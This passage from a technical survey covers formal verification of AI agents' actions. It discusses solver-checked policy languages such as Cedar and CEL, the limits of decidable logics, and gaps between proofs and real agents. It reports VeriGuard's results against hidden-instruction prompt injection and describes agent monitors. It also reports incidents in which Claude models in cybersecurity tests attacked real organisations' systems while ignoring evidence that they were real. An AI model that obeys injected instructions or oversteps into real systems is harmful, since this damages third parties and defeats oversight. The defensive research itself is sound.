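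If the function checked only the first recipient, the proof would fail, and Nagini would return a counterexample or a description of the error. The language model uses that output to rewrite the function or the conditions. Rewriting the conditions is risky, since the proof might then succeed only because the new conditions are too weak. Miculicich and colleagues therefore rely on the user to confirm that the conditions match the rule.

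The finished function then checks every action the agent proposes. It needs structured inputs, such as a list of recipients, and another language model extracts these from the agent's text.

Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard against attacks such as hidden instructions in the data an agent reads. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, 52% of the attacks succeeded and the agent completed 42% of its tasks. With VeriGuard, no attack succeeded and the agent completed 63% of its tasks. A language model that judged each action directly also stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 40%.

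VeriGuard reports an experiment that added the system's parts one at a time. Writing the function, clarifying the rule and running ordinary tests reduced the attack success rate to zero before the formal proof was added. The proof covers inputs that the tests did not try, but the experiment does not show whether that makes a difference in practice.

### Languages that a solver can analyse

Verifying a Python function is difficult because Python can express any computation. Some companies instead write rules in a language so limited that a solver can analyse them automatically.

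Cedar, which Amazon developed, is a language for rules about who may do what. It has no recursion and no unbounded loops, as the unofficial sysdesign-wiki explains. In an example from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, users may view and comment on anything they own. A program called the Cedar Symbolic Compiler translates this rule into a formula:

allowed ⇔ (action = view ∨ action = comment) ∧ user = owner

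An operator can then ask whether anyone but the owner could ever view a resource. To answer, an SMT solver looks for a request that satisfies

allowed ∧ action = view ∧ user ≠ owner

There is none, because the first formula requires the user to be the owner. This holds for every possible user and resource, which testing could not establish.

Cedar's limits keep these formulas in a decidable fragment and exactly equivalent to the rules. Any violation the solver finds is therefore real, and there is no simplification to refine. AWS wrote the compiler in Lean so that it could also prove the translation correct.

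A Cedar rule can use only the information that comes with a single request, so it can't search a log for an earlier No-Flown call. The application would have to keep track of which bookings have passed the check and supply that information with the request. Cedar's analysis would not show whether the application does this correctly.

Google's Common Expression Language (CEL) is also deliberately limited. It is not Turing-complete (Google, *Common Expression Language*), so some computations cannot be written in it. According to pkg.go.dev's *CEL Policy* (2025), plain CEL has no variables, functions or modules, although a companion format can combine several expressions into a larger policy.

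Google's *Common Expressions For Portable Policy and Beyond* (2024) says that formal verification often scales poorly to large amounts of data. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) announced a Z3-based verifier for CEL because AI agents now write and revise access rules themselves, and an agent might write a rule that passes every test but is wrong in cases the tests don't cover.

In one of Google's examples, a rule allows ports 80 and 443, but only in production. An agent shortens it:

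```
Original:   (is_prod && port == 80) || (is_prod && port == 443)
Shortened:  is_prod && port == 80 || port == 443
```

CEL evaluates "and" (&&) before "or" (||), so the shortened rule allows port 443 everywhere. The verifier reports that the two rules differ and gives an example, a request for port 443 outside production.

A CEL rule can also call functions that a company has written in another language, and the verifier may have no definition for them. If a possible violation depends on such a function, the verifier reports "Inconclusive" instead of "Violated". It searches nested data, such as lists of lists, only to a depth the user sets.

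*Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (2026) uses Datalog, a language that allows recursion, so a rule could trace data through any number of steps, from a file the agent read to an email it wants to send. Datalog has no functions like spawn, so a finite log can yield only finitely many conclusions, and evaluation always ends. The system evaluates the rules before each action, using a graph of past events.

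### When the solver gives no answer

Outside a decidable fragment, a solver may run out of time or return "unknown". Agent-C's rules can include multiplication of whole numbers, for which no solver can answer every question. Systems differ in how they handle a timeout or an "unknown" result.

| System | Solver or verifier | What happens without an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Soteria, before the run | Dafny, 10 seconds per stage | it uses the best partly verified plan, with warnings; strict mode requires a fully verified plan |
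| Soteria's monitor | none | the problem does not arise |
| Agent-C | Z3, two minutes | it discards the call |
| Winston and colleagues | Z3 | unspecified |
| VeriGuard | Nagini | it stops trying after a fixed number of rounds; the treatment of timeouts is unspecified |
| Cedar's analysis | an SMT solver | the formulas are decidable, so the solver can always answer given enough time |
| CEL's verifier | Z3 | "Inconclusive" covers undefined functions; the treatment of timeouts is unspecified |

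Soteria can continue with a partly verified plan because the monitor still checks every call. Agent-C has no second check, so it has to reject a call when its check returns no answer. This may block a harmless call, but it never lets an unchecked one through.

Winston and colleagues specify that their checker lets a call go ahead if Z3 finds the formulas satisfiable and blocks it if Z3 finds them unsatisfiable. If Z3 returns "unknown", the checker would block the call if it is programmed to block everything except "satisfiable", but would let the call through if it is programmed to block only "unsatisfiable".

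### Repairing the plan or refining the model

Soteria, VeriGuard and abstraction refinement each use failed checks to revise something different. Soteria's planner changes the plan, and VeriGuard's language model changes the function or its conditions. In abstraction refinement, the prover changes its simplified version of the plan and constraint, while the originals stay the same. None of the systems in this section uses FO-AR or another loop that refines a simplification when a counterexample does not hold in the original.

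If the check fails because of a real mistake, such as the missing No-Flown call, repairing the plan is the right response. But the check can also fail when the plan is fine. For example, a sub-plan might compute a refund that is always positive, while its contract guarantees only that the result is a number. A larger plan then passes the refund to a payment tool that requires a positive amount. Soteria doesn't look inside the sub-plan, so Dafny can't prove that the amount is positive, and the check fails.

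The planner now has to repair a correct plan. It might add an unnecessary test or run out of retries. A refinement loop would inspect the sub-plan, find that the amount is always positive, and add this to the contract, so the original plan would pass.

Checking whether a result proved on the abstraction holds for the actual plan could also expose false certificates, like the one for the plan that refunds one booking using the price of another. That proof succeeds only because both lookups share a tag. If a program repeated the proof with a separate tag for each lookup, the proof would fail and Soteria could reject the plan.

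The CEL verifier does part of this job. It detects when a counterexample may be spurious because it depends on an undefined function, but it leaves the next step to a person. Often that step could not be automated. A refinement loop could examine a sub-plan's code, but an outside tool may provide only its contract. If that contract is too weak, the false alarm will remain until somebody writes a stronger one.

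## Which parts of an agent's specification lie outside the decidable fragments?

MSL, the decidable fragment that FO-AR uses, covers more of an agent's specification than one might expect. For example, it allows any number of sub-agents, as long as each predicate describes one agent at a time. Seven common features of specifications fall outside it, and some cause more serious problems than others.

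An author can still write some of these features as ordinary clauses. A fair search then finds any contradiction that exists, but it may never end if there is none. Other features depend on ideas that no set of clauses captures exactly, such as "after finitely many steps". The statements that follow from such a specification are not recursively enumerable, which means that no program can list them all, so no refinement strategy can prove them all.

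### Objects that agents create

If agents can spawn sub-agents and pass on permissions, the operator may want to know whether a permission can ever reach an agent that should not have it. In 1976 Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman proved that no program can answer this for every set of rules. Their proof uses a row of agents as a computer's memory, where each agent's permissions encode the contents of one memory cell and spawning an agent adds a cell. The rules for passing on permissions can then imitate any program, and a certain permission appears only if that program halts. If agents can't spawn other agents, there are finitely many ways to distribute the permissions, so a program can check them all.

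The undecidability comes from relations between the agents that spawn creates, not from the function by itself. The decision procedure could still handle the agents that alternate between writing and checking because each clause used only one-place properties to describe them.

In the violation encoding, a fair loop finds every leak that the clauses imply but may never clear a safe set of rules. The compliance encoding has a further problem. Unless the theory states that spawned agents are new, a prover may return a model in which an agent is its own grandparent, and a plan that complies gets no certificate. Teucke and colleagues discuss three clauses that express newness, here with *c* as the original agent:

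```
→ Same(x, x)
Same(spawn(x), spawn(y)) → Same(x, y)
Same(spawn(x), c) →
```

These clauses have only infinite models. If there were finitely many agents, the sequence *c*, spawn(*c*), spawn²(*c*), ... would eventually repeat, say with spawn⁵(*c*) = spawn²(*c*). The second clause would let us remove one "spawn" at a time from both sides until we had spawn³(*c*) = *c*, which the third clause forbids.

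Teucke and colleagues proved that any satisfiable set of Horn clauses in MSL has a model with at most 2ᵖ objects, where *p* is the number of predicates, so no such set can require an infinite model. SPASS-AR can still show that the three clauses are satisfiable if it splits Same in two, as it did with Reads, because translating the loosened model back gives an infinite one.

### "Nothing else changes"

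When an agent cancels booking *r*, every other booking stays as it was. People take this for granted, but a prover needs a clause for it, which planning researchers call a frame axiom:

```
Open₀(x) → x ≈ r, Open₁(x)
```

Any booking open before the step is either *r* or still open afterwards. If the author leaves out this condition, the violation encoding can miss a violation that depends on the booking staying open, and the compliance encoding can miss a proof.

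A specification may list sequences of actions that have the same effect, using clauses such as → undo(cancel(x)) ≈ x. This clause has an equation on the right of the arrow, which MSL does not allow. Equations alone can make a question undecidable. In 1947, Emil Post and Andrei Markov independently proved a result which implies that no program can decide, for every such list, whether two given sequences have the same effect. If two sequences do have the same effect, a search for a proof will eventually find one, so equations belong with the features that only risk non-termination.

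Loosening an equation tends to make it useless. If the prover renames the second *x* in undo(cancel(*x*)) ≈ *x*, the result is undo(cancel(*x*)) ≈ *x′*, which makes all terms equal. In the violation encoding, the prover then reports a false violation of almost any prohibition. In the compliance encoding, it appears to prove almost anything, until lifting fails. Teucke and Weidenbach know of only one kind of equation that could be added to MSL without making it undecidable. It has at most one function on each side and no repeated variables, as in f(*x*) ≈ h(*y*). They do not think it promising, because loosening other equations into this form usually leaves an almost trivial theory.

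An author can often do without the equation. If different names always stand for different bookings, the exception for *r* can be a condition of the kind that FO-AR already uses for splitting:

```
Open₀(x) → Open₁(x)     where x ≠ r
```

This clause is in the decidable fragment, but it requires a separate predicate for each step, so it suits plans with a fixed number of steps. For a loop, the step would have to be an argument of the predicate, and Open(*x*, next(*t*)) is nested too deeply for the fragment.

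### Comparing two strings

A rule that an agent may email only addresses ending in the company's domain is easy to check because a finite automaton can read the address letter by letter. The automaton can be written as MSL clauses, with each letter as a function and each state as a one-place predicate.

The difficulty starts when a plan builds two strings in a loop and a rule compares them. Suppose an agent keeps a public and a private log, and in each round it picks one of two templates. The first adds "p" to the public log and "pq" to the private one. The second adds "qp" to the public log and "p" to the private one. The rule is that the logs must never match once the agent has written something. With *e* for the empty log and p(*x*) for the log *x* with "p" added at the end, the clauses are

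```
→ Logs(e, e)
Logs(x, y) → Logs(p(x), q(p(y)))
Logs(x, y) → Logs(p(q(x)), p(y))
Logs(p(x), p(x)) →
Logs(q(x), q(x)) →
```

Running the first template and then the second leaves "pqp" in both logs, so this plan can break the rule. Deciding whether an arbitrary set of templates can break it is Post's correspondence problem, which Post proved undecidable in 1946. Teucke and colleagues give this translation into clauses.

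Loosening preserves some information about which strings can occur in each log, but not about which pairs of strings occur together. A fair loop in the violation encoding will still find a match if one exists. Proving compliance usually requires a fact about all rounds, such as that the private log is always longer, and the clauses above do not supply it.

Whether a string condition outside a loop is decidable depends on its quantifiers. In 1977, Gennady Makanin published an algorithm that decides whether an equation between joined strings has a solution. But Willard Van Orman Quine showed in 1946 that with unrestricted use of "for every" and "there exists", statements about joining strings can express all of arithmetic, so the set of true statements is not recursively enumerable.

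### Loops that count

A plan that processes refunds might count the refunds still to make and the failures so far. Let At₁(*x*, *y*) mean that the plan can be at line 1 with these two counts, and let s(*x*) be the number after *x*. A few lines might look like this:

```
→ At₁(0, 0)
At₁(x, y) → At₂(s(x), y)       add one to the first count
At₂(x, s(y)) → At₁(x, y)       if the second is not zero, subtract one
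At₂(x, 0) → At₃(x, 0)          if the second is zero, go to line 3
```

In the 1960s Marvin Minsky showed that a program with two counters can carry out any computation if it can add one to a counter, subtract one and test for zero. So no algorithm can decide, for every such plan, whether it ever reaches a forbidden line. This is also why the hidden function in the Monadic rule has to count toward nesting depth. If MSL allowed At₂(s(*x*), *y*) on the right of the arrow, it could express all these plans and would be undecidable.

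With one counter, the same lines become At₁(x) → At₂(s(x)), At₂(s(x)) → At₁(x) and At₂(0) → At₃(0). All of these are in MSL, so the prover finishes in the first round, however high the count can go. This covers a plan that only counts its own retries. If a plan has several counters but never tests whether one is zero, it is still possible to decide which lines the plan can reach. Richard Karp and Raymond Miller showed how in 1969, though the computation can be enormous.

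In the violation encoding, a fair loop finds every forbidden line that a two-counter plan can reach. The compliance encoding also needs clauses requiring that the plan get to a line only by a step from another line. These clauses have models in which the plan is at the forbidden line after a run that goes back forever, although every real run has a start.

### An authorisation before every authorisation

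The run that never started appears in its simplest form in a rule that sounds sensible. An agent's authority to approve something has to come from somewhere, so an operator requires an earlier authorisation for every authorisation. Let prior(*x*) be the one that *x* relies on, and suppose the plan makes an authorisation *a*:

```
1.  → Auth(a)
2.  Auth(x) → Auth(prior(x))
3.  Auth(x) → Earlier(prior(x), x)
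4.  Earlier(x, x) →
5.  Earlier(x, y), Earlier(y, z) → Earlier(x, z)
```

Clauses 4 and 5 make Earlier irreflexive and transitive, as any order in time must be. No finite trace satisfies all five clauses, because its first authorisation would have none before it. Taken literally, the rule therefore bans all authorisations.

But the clauses have a model, in which *a* relies on prior(*a*), which relies on prior²(*a*), and so on into an infinite past. They have no finite model, because the chain would eventually return to an authorisation it had already passed, which would then be earlier than itself. A prover that reports these clauses satisfiable is correct, although no agent's trace could realise the model.

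An operator who adds the rule to the plan's clauses and looks for a contradiction will find none, so the plan appears to obey the rule even though every run breaks it. This happens because clause 2 supplies the missing authorisation instead of checking whether the trace contains it. In a violation encoding, the author has to write rules as prohibitions.

The compliance encoding errs on the other side. Suppose the operator repairs the rule by exempting a root authorisation, which only the owner can give, and asks for a proof that nothing happens without it:

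```
Auth(x) → Auth(prior(x))              where x ≠ root
Auth(x) → Earlier(prior(x), x)        where x ≠ root
Auth(root) →
→ Auth(a)
```

The last two clauses negate the constraint by stating that the owner never gave the root authorisation but the plan made an authorisation anyway. This can't happen in a finite trace, so the plan complies. But the prover cannot certify the plan, because these clauses and clauses 4 and 5 are still all true in the model with the infinite past, where the chain never gets back to the root.

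FO-AR does not even get as far as the model. The loop refines forever, as it did on the chain of command among agents.

The same problem regularly arises in verifying distributed systems. *An Infinite Needle in a Finite Haystack* (Elad, Padon and Shoham, 2023) illustrates it with a machine that reads a value in its first round and, in each later round, may output only a value from an earlier round. All its outputs should therefore be identical. The usual proof attempt fails because of a state in which the machine has output *v* in infinitely many rounds, each preceded by another, but never in the first. The machine can then still read a different value, *w*, in the first round. The standard logical description of Paxos, a protocol by which computers agree on a value, has the same flaw.

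Solvers rarely show the user what went wrong. *Experiments on Infinite Model Finding in SMT Solving* (2023) found that current SMT solvers fail even on very small problems of this sort. Elad and colleagues built a tool, FEST, which uses formulas about integers to describe infinite models. For the five clauses above, the description could use one authorisation for each integer up to 0, with *a* as 0, prior(*i*) as *i* − 1, and Earlier(*i*, *j*) as *i* < *j*. Checking clause 3 then means checking that *i* − 1 < *i*, which a solver does at once. FEST found an infinite model for all 21 examples tried, while the existing tools gave no answer.

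*Bounded Quantifier Instantiation for Checking Inductive Invariants* (2017) gives the user a hint in a simpler way, by limiting how many times the solver can apply a rule. If the limit is three for the rule about prior authorisations, the solver finds a finite model with a chain of four authorisations. A higher limit produces a longer chain, and the user can guess that the chain never ends.

Once the cause is known, the author can add that if there are any authorisations, one of them is the first:

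```
Auth(x) → Auth(first)
Auth(x), Earlier(x, first) →
```

In the original five-clause example, Auth(*a*) now implies Auth(first). Clauses 2 and 3 then make prior(first) an authorisation earlier than the first one, which is a contradiction. The two added clauses are an instance of induction that covers only authorisations. A rule about approvals or file reads would need its own instance.

### What it costs to allow only finite traces

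Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that restricting the prover to finite traces makes matters worse in one respect. *Trakhtenbrot's Theorem in Coq* (2021) shows that satisfiability remains undecidable over finite models for any language that is not trivially simple, and a single two-place predicate, such as Earlier, is enough to make it undecidable.

The usual proof describes a program's entire run in a formula, including the contents of memory at each step and a last step where the program halts. The formula has a finite model exactly when the program halts, and no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program halts.

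It is easy to confirm that a specification has a finite model, because a program can go through all finite traces in order of size and test each one. If another program could confirm every specification that has none, we could run the two side by side and always get an answer, which Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out. So the situation for ordinary first-order logic is reversed:

| Models that count | What a program can always confirm eventually | What it can't always confirm |
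|---|---|---|
| all models | that a specification is contradictory | that it is satisfiable |
| finite traces only | that a specification is satisfiable | that it is contradictory |

A prover shows that a plan complies by deriving a contradiction from the assumption that the plan violates a constraint. Over finite traces, no proof system can do this for every compliant plan, whatever its axioms and however the prover refines. Adding induction clauses one by one certifies more plans but never all of them. The violation encoding misses no violations, because deriving one uses only finitely many facts.

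### Data that passes through many steps

An agent keeps a note and a backup that copy each other, and it emails the note. It must never email anything that came from a secret file. Reach(*x*, *y*) means that data can get from *x* to *y* in any number of steps:

```
Flow(x, y) → Reach(x, y)
Reach(x, y), Flow(y, z) → Reach(x, z)
→ Flow(note, backup)
→ Flow(backup, note)
→ Flow(note, mail)
Reach(secret, mail) →
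```

In this violation encoding, the variable *y* occurs twice only on the left of the arrow, so the Monadic rule alone brings every clause into MSL. The prover finds a model in the first round. Difficulties arise again only if the agent creates new files without limit and relates them to one another.

The compliance encoding has to specify when data does *not* reach something. The natural clauses require that any data reaching *z* either flowed there directly or reached something that flows into *z*. These clauses allow a model in which the secret reaches the note because it reached the backup, and reaches the backup because it reached the note, although no data ever left the secret file. The prover finds this model and does not issue the certificate.

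No set of first-order clauses defines Reach exactly. If one did, we could add statements that *b* is reachable from *a*, but not in one step, not in two, and so on for every number. Any finite part of this infinite list is satisfiable, since *b* could be further away. By compactness, a basic theorem of first-order logic, the whole list then has a model. In that model *b* is reachable from *a* but not in any finite number of steps, which contradicts the assumption that the clauses define Reach exactly. A logic with an exact Reach could define the whole numbers as everything reachable from 0 by adding one, so its valid statements are not recursively enumerable. If the plan involves a fixed list of *n* items, an author can avoid the problem by spelling out the paths of up to *n* steps.

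### Amounts and limits

Statements about whole numbers that use addition and comparison but no multiplication form Presburger arithmetic, which Mojżesz Presburger proved decidable in 1929. An agent's specification usually adds its own predicates, as in "for every amount *n*, if the agent has approved *n*, then *n* is at most 500". This rule causes no difficulty by itself, but a language that allows all rules of this form is undecidable, because one free predicate is enough to define multiplication.

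To see how, suppose the two smallest numbers in a predicate Q are 0 and 1, and any two consecutive members *m* < *n* are followed by 2*n* − *m* + 2. That gives 4, then 9, then 16, so Q must be the set of squares. The square of *x* is the member of Q that is 2*x* + 1 less than the next member. Since (*x* + *y*)² = *x*² + 2*xy* + *y*², squares and addition are enough to define *xy*.

Such a language can therefore express all of arithmetic, and by Gödel's incompleteness theorem no program can list all of arithmetic's true statements. No strategy finds every proof in the compliance encoding, although a search in the violation encoding still finds any violation that a finite calculation can demonstrate.

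In practice, solvers have trouble well before this theoretical limit. Elad and colleagues report that SMT solvers returned "unknown" for their small repeating machine when its rounds were numbered with integers. Replacing the integers with an abstract order avoids the arithmetic but allows an infinite past. The specification becomes decidable again if it has no quantifiers, as in many checks of a single tool call, or no free predicates. Giving every number a fixed range also makes it decidable, but the check then ignores amounts outside that range.

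### Rules with "eventually"

The rule "The agent eventually closes every file it opens" belongs to first-order temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to first-order logic. Ludwig and Hustadt state in *TSPASS* that the valid formulas of this logic are not recursively enumerable. "Eventually" means after finitely many steps, and here too clauses cannot express finiteness.

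Whether a run has a last step also affects how violations are encoded. A run without one breaks the rule only by leaving the file open forever, and no finite set of derived facts can show that. If the plan has a last step, the author can forbid open files at that step.

The rule about files belongs to the monodic fragment of the logic, in which each temporal operator applies to a statement about at most one unspecified object. Here "eventually" applies to "the agent closes *x*". The valid monodic formulas have a complete proof system, so a fair prover can find a proof of each one. "If agent *x* borrows file *y*, then *x* eventually returns *y*" is not monodic, because "eventually" applies to a statement about both *x* and *y*. An author could treat each loan as a single object that the agent eventually settles. But monodic formulas could not then express that a loan keeps the same borrower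 from one step to the next, since that again concerns two objects over time.

TSPASS, Ludwig and Hustadt's prover, refutes a claim that something eventually happens by finding a condition that, once true, stays true and prevents it. For example, if a locked file stays locked and nobody can close a locked file, then a file that will eventually be closed is not locked now. Testing such a condition is itself an undecidable first-order problem, so a prover that finishes one test before starting the next may never reach the next. TSPASS advances all the tests together. Ludwig and Hustadt tried it on specifications of simple foraging robots and list five examples, each with at least seven "eventually" statements. TSPASS solved each in under 0.4 seconds. TeMP, an older prover that runs its tests in sequence, failed to solve one within 12 minutes.

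### Ways back to a decidable question

Many decidable fragments have the finite model property, which means that every satisfiable statement has a finite model. *Finite Model Reasoning in Expressive Fragments of First-Order Logic* (2017) notes that any fragment of first-order logic with this property is decidable. A program can search for a refutation and a finite model at the same time, and one of the searches must succeed. Allowing infinite models also makes no difference to which statements are satisfiable. First-order logic with only two variables, for example, has this property. It cannot require an infinite past, because stating that an order is transitive takes three variables.

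A single finite model can show that a system is safe for any number of components. *Finite Model Finding for Parameterized Verification* (Lisitsa, 2010) encodes what a system can reach as what a prover can derive, as in the violation encoding, and uses a finite model finder to search for a model of the clauses. Lisitsa proved that this works for every safety problem that regular model checking, an established method for such systems, can solve.

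The Bernays–Schönfinkel fragment, also called EPR, is the function-free fragment that iProver used to check circuits. If a set of its clauses mentions *n* names and has a model, it has a model with at most *n* objects, or with one object if it mentions no names. The fragment does not allow statements of the form "for every *x* there is a *y*". A less restrictive version sorts objects into types and allows functions between types, provided that no chain of functions leads back to the type where it started. This version allows the airline's rule that every cancellation needs an earlier check for flown flights, because the rule requires a function from cancellations to checks. It excludes the functions spawn and prior because each leads from a type to itself.

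Staying inside EPR can take ingenuity. Elad and colleagues point out that an earlier proof of Paxos stayed inside it only through careful rewriting of both the protocol and the facts to prove. They propose a larger decidable fragment, in which one linearly ordered type may have functions that map it to itself. Their procedure for this fragment also considers infinite models, so it can show why a proof fails, but the person writing the proof still has to add the missing induction.

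Monodic temporal logic cannot express rules that follow two objects together through time. Even with this limit, it is undecidable, since a prover will eventually find a proof if one exists but may never stop otherwise. To make it decidable, the specification's author must also restrict the first-order part, for instance by allowing only one-place predicates and no functions.

A system is state-bounded if there is a limit on how many objects can exist at once, even if it keeps creating new ones forever. For example, an operator could allow five sub-agents at a time and start a new one whenever one finishes. If the rules only test whether two objects are the same, the sub-agents' names don't matter and can be reused. There are then only finitely many states up to renaming, so a program can determine whether a forbidden one is reachable. However, the system can't store an unlimited history.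 A rule against emailing the same customer twice would need a record of every customer the agent has ever emailed.

The crudest restriction is a fixed limit on the length of the plan or the number of objects. He and colleagues limit plan length by rejecting plans with loops. With 20 agents and no functions, the relation Reads becomes 400 yes-or-no facts, and a clause with three variables becomes 8,000 clauses, which a propositional solver can handle. The result covers only runs within the limit. Limiting the number of steps does not limit the values in them, so a single guard that multiplies integers can still be undecidable.

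### Proving one plan at a time

A problem that is undecidable in general can still have cases with short proofs. FO-AR runs forever on the own-store template and the ban on reading a sub-agent's store, but a short induction shows that no agent is its own sub-agent. Proof checkers such as Lean and Rocq support induction, so they can verify this argument.

A language model can look for such arguments in place of the refinement loop. The checker accepts only correct proofs, so a wrong guess only wastes time. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a large use of this approach, in which Anthropic and the company Theorem had Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs had previously taken experts years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for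 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that 239 test programs exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 MB.

According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs are about 180 million lines long for Rocq and about 600,000 lines long for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed.

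Whether a program can crash is undecidable in general. The 64 MB limit makes these particular questions decidable in principle, because a computer with finite memory could try every input. But there are about 2 to the power of 537 million possible inputs, so a proof has to handle loops with a general argument, as it would without the limit.

The software that runs agents is also a natural target for formalisation. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise the company's toolkit for building agents, mainly in Lean. This produced 16 sets of fixes for bugs and race conditions.

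For an agent's plan, the model would propose a condition that holds at the start and after every step, then prove that the condition rules out violations. Tether already does this for the rules of a monitor. The approach can settle plans on which FO-AR never stops, but it may miss a proof that a fair search would eventually find. If the model fails, the operator learns nothing about the plan. Trakhtenbrot's theorem also applies here, so some specifications that hold in every finite trace have no proof, whatever rules the proof checker uses.

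### The seven features compared

| Feature | Result | Violation encoding | Compliance encoding | What restores decidability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between created objects | undecidable, but a fair search finds every refutation | may never clear a safe plan | models may reuse old objects as new ones | one-place properties, or a limit on objects at any moment |
| Equality and frame axioms | undecidable, but a fair search finds every refutation | loosened equations raise false alarms | loosened equations give false certificates until lifting fails | distinct names and conditions such as x ≠ r |
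| Two strings built in a loop | undecidable; with unrestricted quantifiers, not recursively enumerable | finds every match, may never clear a safe plan | proofs need facts about all rounds | tests on one string at a time |
| Two counters with zero tests | undecidable, but a fair search finds every refutation | finds every reachable violation, may never clear a safe plan | models include runs that never started | one counter, no zero tests, or upper limits |
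| Data flow through any number of steps | exact definition not recursively enumerable | decidable for a fixed set of items | models include flows that support each other | a fixed set of items |
| Quantified integers with free predicates | not recursively enumerable | finds violations that a finite calculation shows | no complete search for proofs | no quantifiers, no free predicates, or a fixed range |
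| "Eventually" | not recursively enumerable | no finite set of facts shows a violation, unless the plan has a last step | complete search only for monodic rules | monodic rules with a decidable first-order part |

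## What does a verified result say about the real agent?

A prover lifts a refutation by comparing the simplified clauses with the original ones. This exposes the false alarms and false certificates that loosening creates, but it doesn't test whether the original clauses describe the world correctly. If they don't, a refutation can lift perfectly and still be wrong about the agent. More refinement doesn't help, because every split preserves the meaning of the original clauses, including their mistakes.

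### An exception missing from a rule

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, gives an example from an airline's refund policy. The policy begins with a general rule that passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated get no refund. Much later it lists exceptions, such as passengers the airline refused to board. A language model translated the policy into logic without recognising that the later passage limits the earlier one.

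Suppose an agent plans to refund booking *r*, whose owner the airline turned away at the gate. In a violation encoding, the plan and the broad rule are

```
→ Operated(r)
→ NotTravelled(r)
→ Refunded(r)
Operated(x), NotTravelled(x), Refunded(x) →
```

These clauses contradict each other. They already belong to the MSL fragment, so the prover does not approximate them, and the refutation applies directly to the original clauses. The alarm is still false, because the airline owes this passenger the money. The prohibition needs another condition, NoException(*x*), which the prover could not derive for *r*.

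If the translation had left out the broad rule, the prover would have found a model and approved a plan that refunds everyone who overslept.

### A tool that breaks its contract

A proof about a plan also relies on the tools. Suppose the contract of No-Flown guarantees that if the tool returns true, the customer has flown no part of the booking. The airline forbids agents to cancel bookings that customers have partly flown, and the plan cancels *r* only after the check returns true. In a compliance encoding, the clauses are

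```
→ CheckTrue(r)
CheckTrue(x), Flown(x) →      the tool's contract
→ Flown(r)                    the negated constraint
```

The prover finds a contradiction and certifies the plan. But suppose the tool reads a copy of the database that the airline updates overnight. If a customer flew the first leg this morning, the copy still shows that leg as unflown, so the booking passes the check. The agent then cancels a half-flown booking, even though the proof that it would not do so is valid.

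He and colleagues list accurate contracts among the assumptions behind Soteria's proofs, and their monitor aborts the run if a tool's result breaks its postcondition. The monitor would catch a cancellation tool that returns a booking still marked as active, but only after the tool has run. It would miss the outdated check, because nothing about the answer "true" looks wrong.

A lost connection can also cause two refunds even if the plan contains only one, because Soteria's strict mode lets the model retry an approved call after a network timeout.

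Assumptions about the environment can also be wrong. Anthropic reported four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them online, and they tended to disregard evidence that the systems were real. As a result, they did harm by carrying out planned attacks that would have been harmless in a closed exercise.

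### A predicate that a classifier decides

Some rules use words that no database field settles. Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *VEPA*, give the example of a rule against sending confidential data outside an organisation:

data.sensitivity = confidential ∧ recipient.affiliation = external ⇒ refuse

Once a program knows both values, it can apply this rule exactly. To get them, VEPA has a language model read the proposed action and fill in a form, with "unknown" for anything it can't determine. If the model mislabels a salary list as "public", the program won't apply the rule to it. Nguyen and colleagues therefore limit their guarantees to what happens after the form is filled in.

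In *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use*, a 2026 paper on agents that operate computers, the system uses a vision-language model to judge whether each action should run now. It blocks the action if the probability of "no" reaches a threshold. The operator can set this threshold, and a lower one lets fewer bad actions through but blocks more good ones.

Small error rates add up over many actions. If a classifier misses 1% of confidential files, with independent errors, and an agent tries to send 100 such files, the chance that at least one is sent is about 63%. A proof that the agent never sends a file *labelled* confidential would still be correct when this happens, because the missed files don't have that label.

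### AutoCedar's reviewed targets

Researchers have measured how often translation goes wrong. *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates written requirements into access rules in Cedar, the language whose rules a solver can analyse exactly. In the paper's example, a musician shares an album online. Band members and the producer may download tracks, but nobody may download an embargoed track.

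Before it writes any rules, AutoCedar builds a target to check them against. A language model proposes a vocabulary and then translates each sentence separately. A person or another language model reviews and approves each piece. AutoCedar then uses the approved pieces to compute "floors", which are sets of requests that the rules must allow, and "ceilings", which limit what the rules may allow. For example, one floor requires the rules to let band members download any track from their own album unless it is under embargo.

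A language model then writes the rules, and Cedar's symbolic compiler compares them with every floor and ceiling. If a comparison fails, the model receives feedback on whether to tighten or loosen the rules, usually with a counterexample, but it cannot change the floors or ceilings.

The vocabulary needs careful review. If it describes people only by roles such as "band member", the rules will let members of any band download the album. Every later check uses the same vocabulary, so none of them can detect the mistake.

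On all 221 benchmark tasks that came with a finished target, AutoCedar found rules that met it. These tasks test the search for rules but not the translation. Vatsa and colleagues tested the translation on 200 cases with reference rules, which they had compiled independently, and on 316 access requests taken from requirements for course registration, conference reviewing and medical records.

| Test | AutoCedar | Same model writing the rules directly |
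|---|---|---|
| Rules equivalent to the reference, out of 200 | 178 | 132 |
| Requests the vocabulary could express, out of 316 | 270 | 253 |
| Correct decisions on those requests | 268 | 109 |

Of the 22 cases AutoCedar got wrong, three never finished. In the other 19, the rules passed every check but were wrong because the target was wrong. In 17 of these, the target required the rules to allow requests that the reference denies. So about one in twelve verified rule sets granted access it should have refused.

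The rate could be worse on real documents. A language model wrote the requirements for the 200 cases from structured descriptions, which made them more explicit than people's requirements usually are. Vatsa and colleagues have also not yet tested how well people do as reviewers.

### From an agent's instructions to Cedar rules

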